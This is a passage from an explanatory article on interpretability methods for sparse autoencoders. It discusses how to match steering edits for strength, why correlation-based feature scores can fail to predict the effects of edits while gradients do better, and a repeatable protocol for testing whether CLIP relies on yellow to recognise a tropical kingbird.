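A comparison between two SAEs also depends on how the edits are matched for strength. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt edits to a language model and compared how much the original and rebuilt edits shifted its preference between "is" and "are". The shifts differed by 0.181 points on average when the rebuilt edits had the same total length as the originals, and by 0.021 when they caused the same overall change in the model's output.

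The best method was different for "himself" and "herself". On 24 inputs, matching the length separately at each word position gave an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching the overall change in output and 0.085 for matching total length. The sample is small, but it shows that the same method isn't always closest.

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues looked for feature strengths that reconstructed the activations at least as well as the original ones and gave an edit of the same length at every position, but in a direction as different as possible. In 77 of 478 comparisons, one edit switched the preferred word and the other didn't. Scaling the edits to cause the same overall change in output reduced this to eight. Equal length and good reconstruction therefore don't guarantee that two edits test the same thing. Even when two edits give the same result, both could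 misrepresent how the model works.

These numbers come from language models and may not apply to image models, but the same choice arises there, with patches instead of word positions.

Testing at a single edit strength can give misleading results even within one SAE. At a strength of 150, Joseph and colleagues found that 1,322 of 12,000 sampled CLIP features passed their threshold for steerability, and about 100 sent nearly all the probability to a single word. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) instead measures, in language models, the lowest strength at which a feature produces a fixed change in behaviour, and reports that features with many similar neighbours in the dictionary need less strength than isolated ones. A test at one strength could therefore class an isolated feature as ineffective when it only needs a stronger edit.

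### Can a score identify the features worth editing?

Researchers usually choose a feature because its activity correlates with a class or a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether scores based on such correlations predict the effect of an edit in four language models. In one example, a model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Suppressing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, while suppressing the top-ranked feature hardly changed it, even though that edit was four times as large.

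For example, suppose "blue feathers" and "crest" are always equally strong in photographs of birds, and the classifier uses only the crest. Its blue jay score then correlates perfectly with "blue feathers", but suppressing that feature doesn't change the score. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if ordinary inputs never vary along the direction of an edit, no score based only on activity and outputs can determine the edit's effect. The proof doesn't depend on the inputs being text, so it applies to image models too.

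The model's gradient gives the missing information. If an edit changes the activations by $\Delta$, the predicted change in the score $s$ is

$$\Delta \cdot \nabla s$$

where $\nabla s$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation. Among suppressions that had any effect, this predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from a linear fit between feature strength and output were right in only 17% to 35%. The second range is below chance partly because the fit used only the last word position, while the edit also changed earlier ones. If a feature was inactive at the last position, the fit predicted no effect, which counted as wrong. An image experiment could make the same mistake by ranking features on the [CLS] token and then suppressing them in the patches.

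The gradient was also better for choosing features. In 28 comparisons, it picked the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, while the original ranking did so three times and the linear fit once. But the gradient is only a local estimate, and when Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their highest observed strength, most of the predictions were badly wrong. It can also miss a feature whose effect has levelled off, as with TCAV's zebra stripes. The gradient can therefore suggest which features to test, but the edit is still needed to measure their effects.

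In the self-driving model, too, a feature's response to a red light poorly predicted its effect on braking. The gap may be larger or smaller in image classifiers.

### A repeatable version of the bird experiment

These results suggest a better way to test whether CLIP uses yellow to recognise a tropical kingbird:

1. **Train at least five SAEs from different seeds.** Repeat the experiment at another layer and with another dictionary size if the claim is about the model in general. Training all the SAEs in Li's three main settings took about 2.7 hours on one GPU, so the cost need not be prohibitive, although larger dictionaries take longer.
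2. **Fix the rule for choosing features before running any edits.** For example, use the feature or small group of features that best matches human labels for yellow feathers on the training photographs. Decide in advance which new species would support the hypothesis and which control edits to use.
3. **Edit every kingbird photograph in the test set.** Include those that the model misclassified, but report them separately. Run the same edit on other yellow birds and on birds without any yellow.
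4. **Remove 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the feature.** At each strength, compare the change in margin and the new labels with those from control edits of the same length in each patch.
5. **Report every SAE separately.** Include any in which the rule finds no suitable feature.

The rule in step 2 should select features by what they represent, because the question is about yellow. Choosing the features with the largest predicted effect would instead test which features can change the label. That is also useful, but the researcher must choose the features on one set of photographs and measure their effects on another, as Bau and colleagues did with the ski-resort units.

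Fixing the analysis in advance also exposes disappointing results. Li planned three comparisons before measuring the main settings. In one, matched pairs passed more often than controls, as expected. Another met its target in only one setting, by a single pair, and failed on new images. The third was meant to test whether repeatable features keep their names across seeds, but the available object labels matched too few features. It is therefore still unknown whether the most repeatable features are also the easiest to name.

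Averages can hide disagreement between SAEs. If the label changes on 50% of the photographs on average, all five SAEs could have given results near 50%, or three could have given 80% and two 5%. A confidence interval based only on the number of photographs could be narrow in both cases, although in the second the result depends mostly on the training seed.

The five yellow features don't have to match one another. If they have different directions, but editing each one removes the yellow and changes the label to a species without yellow, the results support the claim about colour but not a claim about any particular feature. If only one SAE gives that result, the researcher should check whether the other edits left some of the yellow in place before concluding that the model doesn't use yellow.
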